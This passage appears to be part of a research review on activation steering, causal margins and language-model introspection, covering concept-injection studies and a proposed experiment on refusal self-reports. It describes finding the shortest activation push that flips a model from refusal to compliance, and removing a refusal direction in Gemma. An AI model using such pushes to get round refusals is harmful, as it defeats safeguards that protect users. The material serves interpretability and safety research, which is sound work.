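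Successful directions can also be perpendicular to one another. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so up to 25 such directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient. A push of length 20 along any one of them would flip the running example. An equal mixture of all 25 is the worst-case direction, which needs a push of length 4.

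Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they considered negligible. However, the added vectors had length 1, which may have been short compared with the steering vectors.

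When the researchers matched the vectors' lengths, adding random perpendicular vectors moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. Random perpendicular directions therefore have a substantial effect on the logits. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further still, a result the researchers emphasise. Replacement should produce a larger change even if every direction affects the logits, because it removes the steering vector's effect as well as adding a random one.

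They also compared ordinary steering vectors with the directions in which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The similar scores are striking if both vectors steer well, but two vectors that hardly steer would also give similar scores.

The theoretical argument is also incomplete because **J** depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) therefore treats the perpendicular part of a steering vector as affecting how steering works. For each test prompt, it recorded the threshold strength at which the target concept first appeared. Prompts with similar difference vectors did not have similar thresholds (correlation −0.034), although different starting gaps could also weaken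 that relationship.

The basic objection to calling a direction "the" direction still holds despite these weaknesses, because it applies even to the answer gap on a single prompt. If some directions don't affect the output, many pushes produce the same change in a concept with the same estimated effect on the output, and the formula behind FishBack explicitly chooses the shortest. A study can report that a direction flips the answer at a given length, or that it is the shortest found in a given unit, but calling it the model's own representation of the concept requires evidence about how later layers use it.

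### What to check after a flip

As with subspace patches, a flip that fails the checks below still counts towards the causal margin for the answer, but it is not evidence that the intervention changed a particular state.

1. Does later computation use the new value? The best test keeps the edit and changes what the model has to do next. If an edit is supposed to change the country under discussion from France to Italy, it should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the neighbouring countries, each in the right way. A push towards "Rome" would pass only the first. Patching in the natural activation at the same site also shows whether that site is normally enough to determine the answer.
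2. Do controls of the same size fail? A steering vector for another task is a useful addition to random directions and differences between ordinary activations. Random directions alone would have made Qwen's function vector look much more specific than it was.
3. Does the push stay within ordinary variation? The study should give its length in natural changes and compare the pushed activation's growth over later layers with that of real activations. It should also repeat the push in other contexts, because an unusual activation can have side effects that appear only in some of them. In an extended version of their small network, Grant and colleagues found that the pushed activation gave the intended answer in one context but a third answer, "C", once a context value passed 0.75. Ordinary activations never gave "C" at values below 1.

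## What the margin says about confidence and self-reports

A large causal margin means an answer is hard to flip, but the answer may still be wrong. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so margins can predict accuracy only if training has made a model's wrong answers easier to flip than its right ones. Some evidence suggests that training has this effect, but most of that evidence comes from related measures rather than margins.

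### Stable answers and correct answers

The closest test is in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, which uses many features to predict whether an answer is correct. One is the flip distance, the length of the perturbation at which the top token changes. The paper tests five equally spaced lengths up to 20. In four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the calibration error (the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy) was about 55% lower than with the best earlier method.

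That improvement comes from all the features together, including output probabilities, which can be measured without a push. The flip distance is also coarse, because it is measured in steps of 4, which can't distinguish a margin of 0.5 from one of 3.5. The exact formula for the margin at the output matrix applies at this site, so an experimenter could use it to test whether the margin predicts correctness better than the answer gap does.

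Other studies measure stability by changing the prompt. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small edits to French test items and recorded which correct answers became wrong. In all six models, these flips were most common in the quarter of items where the top two answers had the closest probabilities. For questions about images, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that stable answers were more often correct. Answers that were stable when the image changed also tended to be stable when the text changed, but the model's confidence explained most of that correlation. Stability may therefore add little information beyond the output probabilities.

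The margin can still add information beyond a model's confidence. The same study trained a classifier on which questions open models answered stably, then used it to pick out correct answers by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. At 92% precision, the classifier found 40% of the correct answers, while Gemini's own confidence found 21%. However, stability in other models measures how hard a question is for models in general, not how close Gemini was to a different answer. Liu and colleagues present their token constraint bound as a safety margin for a prediction, distinct from confidence in it.

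### How a model can be robustly wrong

Suppose a model has learned from many careless texts that Sydney is the capital of Australia. With an answer gap of 6 and a gradient of length 0.5, the linear margin is 12, three times the margin in the running example. The model may also answer "Sydney" however the question is reworded. The margin measures how firmly the model gives this answer, even though the answer is wrong.

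A model can also solve the wrong problem consistently. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Swapping characters in maths problems lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575. One explanation they discuss is that the model turns the garbled prompt into a coherent but different problem and solves that one.

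A simple classifier trained on the activations at the answer tokens raised the AUROC to 0.665, so the activations contained information about correctness that the confidence score lacked. Yadav and colleagues measured confidence, not causal margins, but a consistent answer to the wrong problem could have a large margin too.

### Why self-knowledge should fail near a boundary

Philosophers have a separate reason to care about the distance from a boundary, which concerns knowledge of one's own state. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that people can be in a mental state without being in a position to know it, however carefully they attend to it. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, presents his argument with someone who wakes at dawn feeling cold, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She concentrates throughout on whether she feels cold. The argument compares her state from one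 millisecond to the next:

1. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn. By step 1 she knows it, so by step 2 she feels cold a millisecond later.
4. Repeating this reasoning for every millisecond of the morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon.
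5. At noon she feels hot, so one of the assumptions is false.

Williamson rejects the first and defends the second with a safety condition, which says that a belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have held it falsely in a very similar case. Someone who stopped feeling cold within the next millisecond would probably still believe she was cold, so her belief just before the change would be true partly by luck.

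Selim Berker objects that her belief might stop exactly when the feeling does. She would then have no false belief at any point in the morning, and the second assumption would not follow from safety. Srinivasan replies that safety also covers cases that could have happened but didn't. People who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in very similar ones. So even if her belief stopped when the feeling did, it could easily have lasted a little longer.

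This reply fails if a person can't feel cold without believing it, or believe it without feeling cold. Srinivasan therefore gives a second defence based on confidence. Suppose someone believes that a glass is at least half empty once she is 80% confident of it, and she always reaches 80% exactly when the glass becomes half empty. A moment earlier, she was 79% confident of the same claim while it was still false. Srinivasan argues that this near-belief also prevents her later belief from being knowledge, although a critic could insist that only full beliefs matter. The argument would not apply to someone whose confidence jumped from almost nothing to 80% at the boundary.

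Srinivasan considers such jumps implausible for people. They might occur in language models, because the stable regions described earlier have sharp boundaries. If a model's report about its state changed as sharply and in the same place, the argument would have little force for that report.

### Turning the argument into a test

A model's state and its report about that state can each have a causal margin. If a push in one direction flips the state at a length of 4 but flips the report only at 6, the report is false between those lengths. A report should therefore be less reliable when the state's margin is small.

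A simple model gives the expected curve. Suppose the report depends on the activation's distance from the state's boundary, plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the margin is *M*, the report is correct with probability

**Φ(*M*/σ),**

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations. With σ = 2, accuracy is 50% at the boundary, 69% at a margin of 1, 84% at 2 and 98% at 4.

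The test is limited because a case reached by a small push may not be one that could easily have occurred. The pushed activation may match no prompt, and the shortest push may work through a pathway that ordinary prompts never use. Measuring the margin in natural changes helps, since a margin of 20 natural changes is clearly outside ordinary variation, but ordinary variation may also fail to cross a margin of half a natural change. In the running example, the margin of 4 would be half a natural change if natural changes had length 8. A change of that length with a typical random cosine of 1/64 with the gradient would shift the gap by only 0.06 out of 2.0.

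The share of ordinary rewordings that flip the state is closer to what the philosophical argument needs, but someone still has to decide which rewordings count as similar. Williamson accepts that judgments about similarity depend partly on judgments about knowledge, so no unit of distance is enough to decide this by itself.

### Separating detection from a tendency to say yes

Many experiments ask a model a yes-or-no question about its state. A push can raise the number of correct "yes" answers simply by making the model readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell the cases apart. Let *H* be the share of "yes" answers when the state is present, *F* the share when it is absent, and z the inverse of the function Φ above. The sensitivity *d*′ and the criterion *c* are

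***d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)  and  *c* = −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*)).**

At *d*′ = 0 the reports contain no information about the state. A positive *c* means that the model is biased towards answering no. Suppose a model answers yes in 69% of cases with the state and 31% of cases without it, and a push raises these rates to 84% and 50%. The model now correctly answers yes more often, but *d*′ is still 1.0, and only *c* has changed, from 0 to −0.5.

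A language model's criterion can shift without a reliable change in its sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. In the 14 comparisons where the models did not give nearly the same answer to every text, the criterion moved reliably every time. Sensitivity moved reliably in only three, and its average change across all 14 was 0.10.

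Steering can have the same effect. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how 44 open models decide whether an action is warranted, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. On a separate tool-use benchmark, they then steered five of the models towards acting. Mistral-24B increased its tool calls from 37% to 55% of cases, while its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Sensitivity (*d*′) did not change significantly, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value. They also trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, and sensitivity again showed no significant change. Steering can therefore change many answers without making the model better at telling when an action is warranted.

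Dong and colleagues also separate a high threshold for acting from a preference for the word "no". They ask each question again in a form where "no" means act, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A preference for "no" raises the measured criterion in one wording and lowers it by the same amount in the other. If the two values are 3.5 and −2.5, their average, 0.5, is the threshold for acting, and half their difference, 3.0, is the preference for "no". Four of the 16 models tested had a preference this strong and a threshold close to zero. Rewording self-report questions in the same way would show whether a push that flips the answer changed the model's assessment or only its preferred word.

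#### Predicted refusals near the boundary

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closest to testing the margin-for-error prediction. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then received the same requests in a fresh conversation. Overall, *d*′ was between 2.4 and 3.5, but it was 40% to 75% lower for requests that a model refused only some of the time.

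Much of this drop would occur even with perfect self-knowledge. Each request came in three versions, and models normally refused one or two of them when the request was near the boundary. A model that gave the same prediction for all three could be right at most 67% of the time. The two Claude models scored 75% to 79% on these requests, so they predicted some of the effects of wording. GPT-5.2 scored 66% to 69%. Gondil also attributes the drop to variable behaviour rather than to a failure of introspection. The study defined the boundary by refusal rates, so it didn't measure how far each request was from a flip.

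### Concept injection

Concept injection lets the experimenter control the state that the model reports. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Each steering vector was the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" minus the average activation for prompts about other words. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. This excludes cases where the model only detects something odd in its own text, as it may when recovering from steering.

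At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4, and much stronger injections made the answers incoherent. Lindsey recorded no false detections in 100 trials without an injection. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, when it detected 9 out of 100.

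The boundary here is at zero strength, where nothing is injected, so strength measures distance from the boundary along one direction. Missed detections at low strengths fit the margin-for-error prediction. Failures at high strengths instead occur because the injection also damages the model's ability to answer.

#### Does the injection flip other answers too?

*Detecting the Disturbance* tested whether the model answers "yes" because it detects the injection. The researchers injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and either asked whether it had detected a thought or asked a factual question whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the first layer and a strength of 5, the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts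 had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent 97% accuracy therefore came from a general shift towards "yes".

That accuracy also depended on subtracting the model's initial preference for "no", which was 3.96 logits. A rise of 3.19 logits still leaves "no" ahead on average, so the typical report had not flipped by the stricter criterion of a changed answer.

Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But counting answers can miss a shift in the logits. If "no" leads by 2 logits on the detection question and by 10 on the factual one, a general shift of 3 toward "yes" flips only the first answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but up to 25.8 on questions with no clear answer. Some of those larger shifts exceeded the shift on the introspection question.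 A fair control question should therefore start with about the same gap between the "yes" and "no" logits as the detection question.

Questions that don't involve "yes" or "no" avoid the problem. Llama identified which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It picked the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in an early layer. *Latent Introspection* stopped the injection before asking the model to choose the concept's number from a shuffled list. The answers still contained information about the concept, and a bias towards saying the concept's name can't explain that.

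Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that larger open models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Under the same kind of injection, it sometimes also claimed to feel as though it had hands (29% of coherent replies at one setting). At the layers the researchers considered most reliable, it made such false claims less often than it reported injections. At many other layers, it reported an injection into a different model as often as one into itself. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a more negative result, with none of its eight open models doing better than a sham control.

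#### How Gemma detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts, using 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, mostly at a strength of 4. Some features in later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Features just after the injection respond more as its strength increases, and they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

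For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered detection, and so did subtracting it. A single direction that promotes "yes" can't explain this, because if pushing one way made "yes" more likely, pushing the opposite way would make it less likely. A gate that weakens when the activation moves far enough in either direction fits this result better.

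Before assistant training, the model reported detecting something in about 40% of trials with or without an injection, so its sensitivity (*d*′) was about zero. In the trained assistant, removing the direction associated with refusal raised detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false detections from 0% to 7.3%. Sensitivity after the removal was 1.8. Sensitivity before it can't be calculated exactly, because z(0) is infinite, but it would be 1.1 if the true false-detection rate were 1% and 1.9 if it were 0.1%. Most of the increase in detections could therefore come from a greater tendency to answer yes.

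### Recognising noise in activations

Concept vectors have a meaning that can leak into the answer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this by either setting some activations to zero (dropout) or adding Gaussian noise to the activations for one randomly chosen sentence. All eight models could identify which of two sentences had been disturbed about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. When the researchers instead asked which sentence was about a given topic, the models didn't simply choose the disturbed one.

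These two tests also set a usable range of disturbance strengths for each model. The lower limit was the strongest disturbance at which the model still only guessed, and the upper limit was the strongest at which it answered at least 95% of the topic questions correctly. For noise in Qwen3-32B, the usable standard deviations ran from 0.10 to 0.22. An injection experiment could set its limits the same way.

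When given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of trials that had none. For most models, the rate of reports rose with the strength of the disturbance, reaching at least 66% for dropout and 96% for noise. Neither disturbance caused a similar rise in "yes" answers to questions whose answer was clearly no. Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes, although it could locate a disturbance accurately. A training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made it less likely to say yes without lowering its sensitivity.

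Naming the disturbance was harder, and raw accuracy can mislead here because Qwen3-32B strongly preferred to answer "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it said "dropout" in 95.8% of dropout trials and 95.6% of noise trials, so *d*′ was almost zero. At the highest strengths, the rates were 99.0% and 85.5%, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.3. The model was therefore better at distinguishing the two disturbances at the highest strengths, even though it correctly answered "noise" in only 14.5% of noise trials.

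### Plotting report accuracy against the margin

No published study appears to have plotted the accuracy of a model's reports against a measured causal margin. Fornasiere and colleagues plot reports against the strength of a disturbance, but the experimenter sets that strength. The missing plot would use states that arise from ordinary prompts. Refusal is a suitable one, because the experimenter can observe whether the model refuses:

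1. Take about 1,000 ordinary requests. For each, find the shortest push at a fixed site that flips refusal to compliance or the reverse. Record its length and its size in natural changes.
2. Remove the push and add a question after the request, asking whether the model would refuse it. Use two wordings that reverse the meaning of "yes". Because the question comes after the request, it leaves the activations for the request unchanged.
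3. Divide the requests into five groups by margin, and calculate *d*′ and *c* for each. With 200 requests in a group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.
4. Ask a different model to predict the same refusals. Requests near the boundary may be ambiguous to any reader, so the margin should predict the first model's errors even after accounting for the second model's errors and the answer gap.

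Requests with the smallest margins should be run in fp32, because a flip caused by rounding would make a good report look wrong.

A second experiment could test whether closeness to the boundary causes the errors. Researchers would push each activation halfway to the boundary, which leaves the refusal unchanged, and then ask the model for the report. As a control, they would apply a push of the same length that doesn't move the activation closer to the boundary. If only the first push made the reports less accurate, the likely cause would be the smaller margin rather than the disturbance itself.

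If the reports stayed accurate even at the smallest margins, they might be switching as abruptly as the state does. Or short pushes might be a poor substitute for cases that could easily occur. Plotting the same reports against the share of ordinary rewordings that flip the refusal would help distinguish these explanations.
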